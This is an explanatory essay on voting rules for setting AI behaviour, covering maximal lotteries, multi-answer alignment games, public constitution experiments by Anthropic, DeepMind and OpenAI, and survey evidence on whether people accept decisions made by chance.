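Xiao and colleagues object to the collapse onto a single response. If three people in five prefer one response and two prefer the other, they argue, a fairer model would give the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. Ordinary reward scores can produce this split. The best fit puts the two responses 0.41 apart, and a model trained with β = 1 from a base model equally likely to give either response then splits its answers 60 to 40. Xiao and colleagues require this matching whenever one distribution can fit all the pairs at once. A maximal lottery fails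 the requirement because it gives the majority's response every time. Better training methods will not settle this disagreement, which is the long-standing one between majority rule and proportional shares.

### Several answers at once

A model that can show a user several answers may not have to choose between the majority's preference and the minority's. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) study a model that gives k answers to each prompt and lets the user pick one. They measure how often users like the best of the k answers at least as much as a single answer from any rival model.

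Sampling more answers from a model trained with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) can fail to help users. If slightly more than half of users prefer x to y, the model writes x every time, so a hundred answers are no better than one. Nearly half of users would prefer another model that writes y.

Cai and Zheng change the game to prevent this. Their game has k + 1 players instead of two. Each player writes one answer, and a player wins if the user strictly prefers its answer to all the others. Copying a popular answer is no longer a good strategy, because other players may write it too, and then none of them wins. The developer looks for an equilibrium in which every player uses the same policy, and the final model draws k answers from that policy.

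This guarantees a success rate of at least k/(k + 1) against any rival with one answer, which is two thirds for k = 2 and 90% for k = 9. When k + 1 players draw from the same policy, each has the same chance of writing the user's favourite, so none can win more than 1/(k + 1) of the time. At equilibrium, a rival can't improve on that by switching to another policy. Cai and Zheng also prove that no method can guarantee a higher rate in general. With k = 1, the game is NLHF and the guarantee is one half.

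Suppose 80% of users prefer x, 20% prefer y, and the model gives two answers. In the three-player game, the equilibrium policy produces x two thirds of the time and y the other third.

| | NLHF, two answers | Three-player game, two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority users who see x | 100% | 89% |
| Minority users who see y | 0% | 56% |
| All users who see their favourite | 80% | 82% |

The minority gains a great deal and the majority loses a little, but the overall rate hardly changes, because the model draws its two answers independently and often repeats itself. A model that planned its answers together could show x and y every time and satisfy everyone. Cai and Zheng avoid this approach because the number of possible sets of answers grows exponentially with k, and standard training methods produce one answer at a time. Their own approach is not yet easy to train either. They show that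 gradient-based self-play reaches an equilibrium if it converges, but they know of no general guarantee that it converges when k is more than 1.

Halpern and colleagues describe other ways to keep several views available. A developer can train a small group of reward models whose combined choices match the split among raters, then train a policy for each. The system can show each policy's answer, merge the answers into a statement of common ground, or use the policy that best fits what the user has asked for.

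These methods suit questions where each user can get a different answer without affecting anyone else. They do not help when a model must make one decision for everybody, such as who receives a donated kidney, or when a company must adopt a single constitution.

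## How have collective constitution experiments counted votes, and what would a lottery change?

Several AI developers have asked the public to help set rules for their models, or have built tools that could be used for this. None of the main experiments has used a maximal lottery. In most of them, a lottery would have changed little, because the ballots were very unlikely to produce a majority cycle or because company staff made the final decision.

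### A thousand Americans on Polis

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They admitted only people who had recently come across generative AI in the news or in conversation, because people in earlier trials without this filter had submitted off-topic statements.

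The 1,002 participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on each other's statements. They could agree with a statement, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports an average of 34 votes per person, although these totals give 38. Moderators cut the list to 275 statements, so a typical participant voted on about one in eight.

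Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by how similarly they vote, and here it found two. It then gives each statement a score called group-aware consensus, which multiplies together the share of each group that agrees:

GAC(s) = Π P(agree | g, s),

where the product runs over all groups g. The non-profit behind Polis explains the calculation in The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*. It estimates each share as (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2), so a group that has not yet voted on a statement counts as 50%. A pass counts as a vote but not as an agreement.

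The score lets a small group lower a statement's rank even when overall support is high. Suppose one group has 800 members and the other has 200. If all 800 and 140 of the 200 agree with a statement, it has 94% support overall but a score of 1 × 0.7 = 0.70. A statement with 86% support in both groups ranks higher, with a score of 0.86 × 0.86 ≈ 0.74.

The constitution that Anthropic's staff had written for Claude contained 95 distinct ideas, so Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. This made the effective threshold a score of 0.723, which a statement can reach with about 85% agreement in each group, or with 72.3% in one group if the other is unanimous. After editing, the public constitution had 75 principles (Anthropic, 2023).

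Polis multiplies the groups' shares of agreement to look for common ground, while Remesh, a similar platform, uses the lowest share in any group. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two scores can rank statements differently even when the statements have the same overall support. In the paper's example, one group contains 70% of participants, the other contains 30%, and 60% of all participants agree with a statement. Remesh's score is highest when 60% of each group agrees. Polis's score is 0.36 in that case, but it reaches its maximum of 0.43 when everyone in the smaller group and 43% of the larger group agree.

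Blair and colleagues also object that both platforms divide participants into groups in only one way, which may miss other important disagreements. To score a statement, they propose taking each of the other statements in turn, splitting participants by whether they agree with it, and checking how well the statement being scored does on both sides. They then average the results across all the splits. In their tests, this was much less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's method.

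### What the public constitution changed

Anthropic trained two models that were identical except for their constitutions, one written by the public and one by staff. The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

| Test | Public constitution | Staff constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
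| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo rating) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (Elo rating) | 0 | 22 |

The gap in harmlessness means that raters would prefer the staff model about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call the gap barely statistically significant, while Anthropic reported no significant difference. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It was also more likely to answer controversial factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, for example, it explained why scientists agree that the landing happened, while the staff model declined to answer.

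None of these tests measured how closely either model followed its constitution. Anthropic also used the same training prompts for both models, and later called this "likely a mistake" because some public principles had little to do with those prompts. So although the results show that a publicly written constitution can produce a usable model, they provide little evidence about whether counting the votes differently would have produced a better one.

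### Why agree/disagree ballots cannot form a cycle

Suppose every participant had voted on every statement, and had either agreed or disagreed. The natural reading of such a ballot is that a voter prefers the statements they agree with to those they disagree with, and is indifferent within each class. Let aᵢ(x) be 1 if voter i agrees with x and 0 otherwise, and let A(x) be the total number who agree with x. Then:

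- M(x, y) = Σ (aᵢ(x) − aᵢ(y)) = A(x) − A(y).
- If x beats y and y beats z, then A(x) > A(y) > A(z), so x beats z.

The margin between two statements is the difference in their approvals, so no cycle can arise. The maximal lottery and its sign version both pick the most approved statement with certainty, and use chance only if several tie for first place.

The voters' underlying preferences may still contain cycles that the ballot does not record. Suppose each of the hundred essay voters agrees with their top two responses and disagrees with the third. The refusal (C) gets 73 approvals, the essay with the opposing case (B) gets 69 and the plain essay (A) gets 58. The lottery then selects C every time, although it gave C only a 16% chance when the same people submitted rankings. This result depends on where people draw the line between agreeing and disagreeing. If the 42 voters who rank B first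 agree only with B, C falls to 31 approvals and the lottery always selects B.

A lottery over single statements would also have been unsuitable for the Anthropic experiment, because it would have picked one principle and a constitution needs dozens. On the votes cast, repeating the lottery and removing the winner each time would have listed the statements in order of approval. That list would differ from the Polis ranking mainly where one group liked a statement much less than the other did, and such statements seem to have been a minority. For half of the statements, the shares agreeing and disagreeing differed by at least 75 percentage points.

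Huang and colleagues considered keeping every statement and using higher-scoring ones more often in training. A maximal lottery would be a poor way to set weights for this purpose, because it would give one statement all the weight when majority preferences contain no cycle.

### Passes and missing votes

Real Polis ballots are neither complete nor limited to two answers. Suppose 100 people vote on three statements as follows:

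| Voters | Statement A | Statement B | Statement C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Agree | Pass | Disagree |
| 35 | Disagree | Agree | Pass |
| 25 | Pass | Disagree | Agree |

An organiser has to decide how to count a pass. They could treat it as a failure to agree, as Polis's score does, or as a middle grade, so that a voter prefers a statement they passed on to one they disagreed with. They could also leave a voter out of any comparison involving a statement that voter passed on.

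| Meaning of a pass | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as disagreeing | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Middle grade | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Leave the voter out of that comparison | 25% | 40% | 35% |

The last two readings produce cycles that run in opposite directions. If passes count as a middle grade, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If passes are left out, B beats A, A beats C and C beats B. A lottery would therefore make this minor coding decision matter a lot, and organisers would have to settle it before they saw the votes.

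Missing votes can create false cycles, because different groups of people then judge different pairs. If the participants in Anthropic's experiment had spread their votes evenly over the 275 statements, only about 15 to 20 people would have voted on both statements in each pair, few enough to make false cycles a real risk.

An organiser can avoid both problems by giving each statement a single score, such as its approval rate among those who saw it, but this leaves nothing for a lottery to resolve. The choice of voting rule matters only if people rank the options or compare them directly.

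### Schulze's method in the Habermas machine

The Habermas machine, Google DeepMind's AI mediator, collects rankings from people. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes tests with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of about five. The questions were about public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, but a group could discuss an AI's principles in the same way.

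1. Each member privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts 16 statements from these opinions, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. Schulze's method picks the winner.
3. The machine repeats this until it has four finalists.
4. The members rank the finalists themselves, and Schulze's method again picks the winner.
5. The members criticise the winning statement, the machine writes revised versions, and the members rank those.

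Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of trained but non-professional human mediators 56% of the time. In one set of experiments, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% before the discussion to 38.6% after it. Agreement did not increase among people who only read and rated each other's opinions. An online citizens' assembly of 200 people, representative of the UK population, produced similar results.

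These comparisons do not test the voting rule. The essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* reports that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to how strongly people endorsed the statements. But that election includes both the predicted rankings and the rule for counting them, so Schulze's method may have contributed little to the effect. According to the essay, developers could also use a different counting rule, such as one that gives minorities more weight.

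A maximal lottery would select the same statement as Schulze's method whenever there was a Condorcet winner. If five people rank four statements at random, there is no Condorcet winner about 14% of the time. With 16 statements, there is none roughly half the time. Real groups should have a Condorcet winner more often. A lottery would therefore matter most in the first election, among the 16 drafts, mainly by putting more varied statements among the finalists. In the second election, chance would occasionally decide which statement the group went on to criticise. That seems fairly harmless, since the members could still ask for changes.

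A lottery would not answer the main objection to Schulze's method, which is that it lets a slim majority override everyone else. Chooi and colleagues, who raise this objection, want a guarantee for minorities in every discussion. Tessler and colleagues estimated that the opinions of minorities, who made up 29% of members on average, had a weight of 29% in the machine's first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Chooi and colleagues point out that these are averages across many groups. A maximal lottery is just as majoritarian as Schulze's method and could not guarantee minorities more in any single group.

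### Several statements for several groups

Generative social choice uses a language model to write a slate of statements that together represent a population. As Chooi and colleagues describe it, the procedure relies on two kinds of query. A generative query asks for a new statement that would suit particular people as well as possible, and a discriminative query asks how a person feels about a given statement. The slate is meant to be proportional, so if a fifth of the participants share a view, one statement in a slate of five should represent them.

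A maximal lottery cannot guarantee proportional representation, even if the options are whole slates. Suppose a slate has three places, 60 participants want statements a, b and c, and 40 want d, e and f. The 60 prefer the slate of a, b and c to any other slate, so it is the Condorcet winner and the lottery always selects it. A proportional rule would give the 40 at least one place.

Because its statements may contradict each other, a slate works better as a report on what people think than as a constitution.

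### OpenAI's survey of the Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution is the Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses and explained their choices. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec.

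OpenAI describes no voting rule for combining these rankings. It had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, then looked for places where people disagreed with the model. People and the model agreed about 80% of the time on average. They disagreed mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed some and rejected others. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

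A maximal lottery could have replaced one step of this process by identifying, for each prompt, the response that beat each of the other three, or giving probabilities if there was none. This would have made it clearer when the public as a whole, and not just some participants, disagreed with the document. Somebody would still have had to work out which general rule explained people's choices on particular prompts, which is where OpenAI's staff exercised most of their judgement.

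Public input still has only an advisory role at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), anyone at the company can propose changes, and staff from many departments approve the final text. The company says it has made many changes in response to public feedback, including feedback forms, published criticism and "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs". It describes no binding public vote. In 2025, it said it would be less likely to adopt changes to the rules with the most authority.

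When Anthropic published its public constitution experiment, Claude still used the constitution written by the company's staff. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, later used the public constitution's 75 clauses to compare versions of Llama, an open model from Meta. They used six methods to combine the comparisons, including the Borda count and Copeland's rule. All six ranked the same version first, the one trained on ratings from a demographically balanced panel. They did not try a maximal lottery, but it would probably have selected that version too, given how consistently it won.

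### Data that could reveal cycles

Some of these projects have published their data, so other researchers could check how often a lottery would have used chance.

| Data | What people did | Could it reveal majority cycles? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Polis votes | Agreed, disagreed or passed on some of the statements | Only cycles that come from passes or missing votes |
| Habermas machine | Ranked statements in small groups | Yes |
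| OpenAI's 2025 survey | Ranked four responses to each prompt | Yes, if enough people ranked the same responses |
| PRISM, the preference data that Sana and colleagues used | Scored responses in their own conversations | No, because different people scored different responses |

The Habermas machine's data look especially suitable. *Habermas Machine Dataset*, a description of the files, lists both comparisons between candidate statements and participants' final rankings. Each group is a complete electorate, so a cycle among its members' rankings would be real, not an accident of sampling. But the groups are tiny, and their questions are about British politics.

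OpenAI's data bear more directly on how an AI should behave. A researcher could compute the six majority margins between the four responses to each prompt, count the prompts without a Condorcet winner, and resample the participants to see which cycles persist. If a large group ranked the responses at random, about 18% of prompts would have no Condorcet winner, so a much lower figure would suggest that a lottery is rarely necessary. Nobody appears to have published this count for either dataset.

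### When popular clauses contradict each other

Voting on one clause at a time left the thirteen voters in Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker's example with an empty constitution. It can also produce a document that nobody could follow. Suppose three people vote on these clauses:

1. Answer every question about drug doses.
2. Ask for the user's age before answering a question about drug doses.
3. Never ask for a user's age.

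| | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chloe | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each person's view is consistent. Ana wants the model to check the user's age and then answer, Ben wants it to answer without checking, and Chloe wants it not to answer such questions. But each of the three clauses wins a majority, and no model can obey all three.

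A separate maximal lottery for each clause would not help. With only two options, in or out, the lottery always follows the majority, so it would also adopt all three clauses. Random dictatorship with a separate draw for each clause would include each one with probability two thirds, so it would still adopt all three, and produce an inconsistent document, about 30% of the time (8/27). Drawing one person and adopting all of that person's choices would always produce a consistent document.

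The high threshold in Anthropic's experiment protects against this problem better than a simple majority does. Suppose six clauses cannot all hold together, and every participant's answers are complete and consistent. Each participant then rejects at least one of the six, so average support for the clauses is at most five sixths, or 83%, in each group. For all six to pass the threshold, average support across the two groups would have to be at least 85%, so a contradiction among six or fewer clauses cannot get through. This guarantee is only approximate with real Polis data, because most participants saw only a fraction of the statements. The threshold also excludes many clauses that most people support.

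A constitution can tolerate some contradictions if it states which rule takes priority. OpenAI's Model Spec gives each rule a level of authority, and the rule with more authority prevails in a conflict. But people then have to agree on how to rank the rules, and majority preferences about that ranking can also form a cycle.

### One draw or many

Organisers can also hold one vote on complete drafts and leave the contradictory ones off the ballot, so that the model can follow whichever draft is drawn. In the vote on drug doses, seven of the eight possible drafts are consistent. If Ana, Ben and Chloe each rank the drafts by how many of the three clauses are handled the way they want, one maximal lottery gives each person's favourite draft a one-third chance.

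The disadvantage of a single draw is that it decides every topic at once. Suppose a constitution covers ten topics, and each topic has three competing wordings whose majorities form a balanced cycle. Three equal camps each favour a different wording on every topic. With one draw among the camps' three drafts, each camp has a two-thirds chance of getting none of its favourite wordings. With a separate draw for each topic, that chance is less than 2%, but the draws can produce 59,049 different documents, most of which nobody would have written.

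Separate draws are much easier for voters. For ten topics with three wordings each, a voter makes at most 30 short comparisons, about as many decisions as participants made in Anthropic's experiment. Comparing every pair of the 59,049 complete documents would take about 1.7 billion comparisons. A shortlist of six drafts needs only one ranking, but if each draft had 75 principles, like Anthropic's public constitution, a careful voter would have to read 450 principles. Few people are likely to do so, and many would probably judge a draft by a few familiar issues or by who endorsed it.

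A compromise is to group only the clauses that affect each other. The three clauses on drug doses could form one package with several versions, while a clause on crude jokes could be voted on separately. Alternatively, organisers could settle the clauses one by one and skip any that contradict those already adopted. In the example, the last clause would then drop out, so whoever set the order would in effect choose among the three drafts.

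### Who writes the options and edits the result

Under any of these methods, someone has to decide what goes on the ballot. In Anthropic's experiment, the organisers wrote the first 21 statements, including seven inspired by the staff constitution. Huang and colleagues think these made little difference, because only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them. Moderation probably mattered more. The moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and hateful statements, but also ideas they considered irrelevant or beyond what a constitution could achieve, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

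After the vote, the organisers also reworded the statements as training instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They combined similar statements, partly to avoid giving an idea extra weight because several people had submitted it. One principle against racism and sexism, for example, came from three separate statements. Nobody voted on the combined principles, which may have less support than their parts. If 85% of people agree with each of three statements, as few as 55% may agree with all three.

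A maximal lottery would make it unnecessary to remove exact copies, but organisers would still have to deal with near-copies.

In the Habermas machine, a language model drafts the statements. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that Tessler and colleagues had no special mechanism to ensure that the drafts covered a range of views, and only prevented exact repeats. If the model never drafts a statement that a minority would want, no counting rule can select one. OpenAI chose both the prompts and the responses for its survey. It tried to cover the range of realistic opinions with three of the four responses, and took the fourth from its own model GPT-4o.

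Whoever controls the ballot can decide the result, even if everyone votes honestly and the votes are counted correctly. In the essay vote, an organiser who leaves out the refusal (C) makes the plain essay (A) certain to win. Leaving out A makes B certain to win, and leaving out B makes C certain to win. This is true of any rule that follows the majority when there are two options, including Schulze's method and the Borda count.

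In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed a 2023 programme in which OpenAI funded ten teams to design procedures for public input. They encourage other forms of participation, possibly from outside the technology industry. An outside body could decide which drafts go on the ballot. Companies that choose the drafts themselves can at least let others check how they do it. Anthropic published its Polis data from before and after processing, together with the code, so anyone can restore the deleted statements and see what would have changed.

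## Would people accept an AI rule chosen partly by chance?

Allan Gibbard complained in 1973 that deciding an election by drawing one ballot at random "leaves too much to chance", and many people would probably say the same about choosing an AI's rules by lot. The complaint applies more strongly to the method Gibbard described, known as random dictatorship, than to maximal lotteries, which use chance only where majorities contradict each other.

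The economist Roger Myerson, quoted by Rivest and Shen, objected that a random outcome depends partly on things unrelated to voters' preferences. Following the political scientist William Riker, he concluded that it cannot be "a pure expression of the voters' will". Rivest and Shen think the opposite is true. For any rule that always names a single winner, there is another rule whose outcomes voters prefer on average, but no rule has this advantage over a maximal lottery. Single-winner rules also need something outside the ballots to settle a balanced cycle. This is a good answer to Myerson, but an advantage on average may not be much comfort to people who lose a draw.

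Rivest and Shen recommend the rule for practical use, noting that American towns already settle tied elections by chance. In 2009, candidates for a council seat in Cave Creek, Arizona, drew cards, and a coin toss chose the mayor of Wendell, Idaho. In 2010, dice settled a council race in Sealy, Texas. But those were exact ties, which everyone can recognise. Rivest and Shen call any vote without a Condorcet winner a "generalized tie", and the 58 essay voters who prefer A to B may be hard to persuade that they have tied with the other 42.

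Maximal lotteries seem to have had little use beyond online voting tools, such as the two that Brandl and colleagues list. The political scientists Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover, quoted in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, thought that nothing could be fairer than such a lottery, but that public opinion "must first be consulted, and perhaps educated". Nobody appears to have asked people what they think of using maximal lotteries for elections or for an AI's rules. The closest evidence comes from experiments on coin tosses and on chance in automated decisions.

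### Why people reject a fair coin

Keren and Teigen (2010), in *Decisions by coin toss*, ran ten experiments, mostly with Dutch students. In the first, a hospital has one free intensive care bed and two patients who will die without it, a 69-year-old woman and the 32-year-old man who caused the accident that injured them both. In one group of students, 59% judged the arguments for saving each patient equally strong. In a second group, who were asked to decide what to do, only 17% chose to toss a coin. Keren and Teigen found the same pattern for a kidney transplant, but it weakened as the stakes fell.

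| Decision | Judged the arguments equally strong | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the intensive care bed | 59% | 17% |
| Who gets the kidney | 53% | 26% |
| Whose name comes first on an article | 42% | 30% |
| Whether to see a play or a concert | 42% | 52% |

The wording also mattered. In another experiment on the intensive care bed, with three groups of about 40 students each, 30% agreed to "toss a coin", 67% to "use a random device" and 78% to give both patients "an equal chance". The students did not seem to think coins were unfair, since the coin was the most common choice for the fairest method when the doctors had already agreed to decide at random. They apparently accepted equal chances in principle but disliked tossing a coin for someone's life.

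Two changes to the story made the coin more acceptable, though neither made it popular. When the two doctors firmly disagreed, 48% of students chose the coin, compared with 23% in the original. A majority cycle is also a deadlock, so organisers might win support for a draw by showing people that every option loses to another. In the kidney experiment, the coin's average rating rose from 3.7 to 5.5 out of 10 when the doctor was related to one of the patients. People might likewise prefer a draw to letting an AI company choose a rule in which it has a commercial interest.

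The most relevant survey that Keren and Teigen cite was about a public decision on where to store Switzerland's nuclear waste. Only 26% of a large representative sample found a lottery acceptable. More people accepted negotiations or a decision by parliament, or even by foreign experts. However, that lottery would have replaced any discussion of the sites' merits, whereas a maximal lottery comes after a vote, which can rule out most of the options.

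### Chance in automated decisions

People may judge a machine that uses chance differently from a doctor who tosses a coin. *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas* (Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz, 2021) found considerable support for random decisions by machines. In an online survey, 389 Americans decided what a self-driving car should do if it had to kill either one pedestrian or two. About 68% wanted it to kill one, and 31% wanted it to choose at random. Another 372 Americans considered an algorithm that could send a specialist to only one of two critically ill patients. One was 50 years old with a 75% chance of survival, and the other was 59 with an 85% chance. In this case, 51% wanted the algorithm to choose at random.

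The hospital question was adapted from Keren and Teigen's kidney problem, in which only 26% chose the coin. Several differences could explain the gap. The hospital question offered a "random draw" instead of a coin, an algorithm made the decision, and the respondents were Americans living through the COVID-19 pandemic.

Bodenschatz and colleagues also tested choices with real money. In a German laboratory, 50 students each decided which of three other people would lose their earnings, which averaged €8.70 per person. They could take away one person's earnings, take away the other two people's, or let a computer choose between these outcomes with equal probability. Letting the computer choose raised the expected number of losers from 1 to 1.5, yet 46% did so. In a hypothetical version, 35% of 52 students chose the computer. These groups are too small to show that real money made people more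 willing to use chance. Another 72 students rated how moral each choice was, and half of them gave their highest rating to the random draw. Evidently, many people see it as more than a way to avoid a decision.

Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024) got a much less favourable result in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*. They asked 358 American adults what should happen when two equally good AI models disagree about a person. Each respondent considered one of eight tasks, such as selecting people for tax audits, detecting tumours or upgrading airline passengers, and chose between pairs of solutions. Respondents chose a human expert in 79.5% of the pairs that included one, and a random outcome in 27.9% of the pairs that included that. They also tended to prefer keeping the first model's decision to choosing at random, although someone who encounters the system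 only once could not tell the difference.

Meyer and colleagues suggest that people may value a fixed model for its predictability, or may assume that machine learning can always find a right answer. Random choice was about 11 percentage points more popular when the system gave out rewards than when it imposed penalties. Many respondents suggested a random choice for seat upgrades before seeing the list of solutions.

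The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if we compare the alternatives participants were offered. Bodenschatz and colleagues offered a choice between harming particular people and drawing lots, while Meyer and colleagues also offered a human expert. People may still want an expert to try to resolve a majority cycle, even though no expert can do so by finding the right answer, since the voters disagree about values.

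A third survey suggests that people can think chance is fair and still not want it. *Do Moral Robots Always Fail?* reports that 330 people rated random decisions by machines as the most just and morally right in ambiguous situations, yet slightly more of them preferred decisions based on ethical rules.

None of these participants had voted on anything, and most of the decisions had identifiable winners and losers. A better test for AI rules would be to show people a real majority cycle and ask them to choose between a maximal lottery, the winner under Schulze's method and a decision by the developer.

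### Equal claims, reasons and blame

The usual philosophical argument for lotteries starts from equal claims. Two patients with equally strong claims to one kidney can't share it, but they can have equal chances of getting it. The philosopher John Broome, among others, has defended lotteries on grounds of fairness. A critic may ask what the chance was worth to the losing patient, who gets nothing either way. A defender can reply that both patients had the same prospects, and that nobody judged the loser's life to matter less.

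This argument does not fully fit maximal lotteries, because it depends on who holds the equal claims. If voters hold them, each voter should have the same chance of deciding, which is random dictatorship. If the options hold them, each option should have the same probability, as it does under a maximal lottery when the options form a perfectly balanced cycle. The probabilities of 38%, 46% and 16% in the essay vote fit neither case. They have to be justified by majority rule, because no other lottery wins more votes on average.

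The case for random ballots rests instead on averaging over many draws. In 1984 the legal scholar Akhil Reed Amar described how each district could elect its representative by drawing one ballot at random. Over many districts the luck would largely even out, and the legislature would roughly reflect the national vote. A party with 1% of the vote would have almost no chance of winning a majority in a 50-seat assembly. *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* likewise attributes the fairness of lottery methods to their average results over many decisions. This argument does not support choosing a single constitution by lot, because there would be only one draw.

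Critics of lotteries say that important decisions should rest on reasons. Keren and Teigen describe a Michigan judge who was publicly reprimanded for tossing a coin to decide where two girls in a custody dispute would spend Christmas. A New York judge was censured for tossing a coin between jail sentences of 20 and 30 days. The critics complained that the judge had not reasoned his way to the sentence, not that the sentence was wrong. Supporters of maximal lotteries can answer that the votes supply reasons for excluding some options and for setting the probabilities of the rest. The supporters cannot explain why the draw produced C and not A, but anyone who picks C without a draw has to explain why the 69 voters who prefer B should lose.

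Chance can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. In *Randomness*, an interview for the telecoms company Orange, the physicist and philosopher Alexei Grinbaum argues that a random choice removes the machine "from the field of ethical judgement", although it does not erase the harm. The people who built the machine can still be judged. If a developer puts a dangerous answer into a draw and the draw selects it, the developer is as much to blame as if the model had always given that answer.

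People who expect to lose under a fixed rule may have reason to accept a random draw. *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems* (Bodenschatz, 2025) considers this for self-driving cars. Many people want these cars to minimise deaths but would not buy one that was certain to sacrifice them. A car that chose at random would give its passengers some protection without always putting them first. A random draw could be a similar compromise between groups of voters if each group preferred a chance of its favourite rule to the certainty of another group's.

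### When the draw happens

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* argues that chance is more acceptable in frequent, minor decisions than in rare, important ones. Choosing an American president by lottery would be highly controversial, but co-workers could use a lottery to decide where to eat lunch each day, and an internet radio station could use one to choose songs. Luck evens out over many draws, so people who dislike risk have less to fear. On this view, a lottery is suitable for choosing a single AI response but not a constitution.

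Language models already choose their words partly by chance. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so two people who send the same request often get different answers. If a maximal lottery were used to choose the kind of response, the probability of each kind would come from votes instead of training.

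Users may not mind if chance affects the model's choice of words, but they may well mind if it leads the model to help one person and refuse another. The table compares three times at which a developer could draw from the essay lottery.

| | One draw fixes the rule | A new draw each month | A draw at every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can users predict what the model will do? | Yes, after the draw | Yes, until the next draw | No |
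| Do two users with the same request get the same treatment? | Yes | Yes, in the same month | Only 38% of the time |
| What must investigators know after harm? | The rule | The rule and the date | The record of that draw |
| Does it help to try again? | No | Only after the next draw | Yes |

The table assumes the model reliably follows the drawn rule. In practice, a model with a fixed rule would still vary its wording and sometimes make mistakes.

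Making a new random draw for every answer is the worst option for equal treatment. Suppose campaigners for two rival parties each ask for a one-sided essay. In about 12% of cases, one gets the plain essay and the other gets a refusal. Both had the same chances, but the one who was refused may suspect political bias and could not rule this out from a single conversation. Meyer and colleagues cite research in which conflicting outputs from a generative AI system lowered people's trust in it.

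Retrying is a bigger problem because it changes the result of the vote. A user who wants the plain essay has a 38% chance of getting it on the first try, but a 76% chance within three tries and 91% within five. Since users don't retry to get a refusal, repeated draws favour the most permissive option, and the 16% chance that the lottery gives to declining has little effect on a determined user.

Developers could make retrying harder by drawing once per account or once per distinct request. With one draw per account, one person could always get essays while another never did, and users could open new accounts to get another draw. With one draw per request, everyone who typed the same words would get the same treatment, but users could get a new draw by rewording the request unless the developer recognised it as the same question.

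Monthly draws avoid most of these problems, but businesses that build products on the model would have to cope with frequent changes. A year of draws also has about a 12% chance of never selecting the refusal. The developer could instead treat the probabilities as shares of time. In a 50-week cycle, the model would write the plain essay for 19 weeks, add the opposing case for 23 and refuse for 8. This needs no draw, except perhaps to set the order, and users would know the schedule in advance. But they could then wait for a convenient week, and the week before an election would matter much more than the others.

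A single draw gives the most predictable behaviour and the most equal treatment, but the losers have no second chance until the next vote. An option with a 16% probability could govern every conversation for years. Meyer and colleagues discuss work on hiring software by Creel and Hellman, who worry about arbitrary decisions at this scale. If one employer has an arbitrary rule, a rejected applicant can apply elsewhere, but if every employer uses the same software, the applicant may find no job at all. If three AI developers each held their own draw, there would be a 76% chance that at least one model wrote the plain essay. Users would have more choice, but they could also get around a refusal by switching models.

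The best time for the draw therefore depends on what people are voting on. Drawing anew for each answer suits matters such as tone or the choice between several good summaries, where variety does no harm and retrying is welcome. If the vote decides whether the model may do something, the draw should set a lasting rule.

### Options to keep out of the draw

Keren and Teigen suggest that people object most to chance when it affects protected values, which they refuse to trade against anything else. Most people would not accept even a small chance that a model explains how to build a bomb. There is also a practical reason to exclude such answers. If a model gets a request ten million times and makes a new random draw each time, an option with a one-in-10,000 chance will come up about a thousand times.

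Organisers have to exclude forbidden options before they compute the lottery. Suppose they decide that the model must not decline to write the essay (option C). If they remove C from the ballot, A wins with certainty. If they compute the lottery with C included and draw again whenever C comes up, A has only a 45% chance of winning and B has 55%. The second method lets a forbidden option influence the choice between the permitted ones. A safety filter that blocks certain answers after the draw has the same effect.

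Whoever controls the ballot can decide the result, so organisers should publish their grounds for excluding options before anyone votes. A short list of grounds, such as serious danger to life, would make it harder for them to remove an option just because they expect it to win.

### A draw that anyone can check

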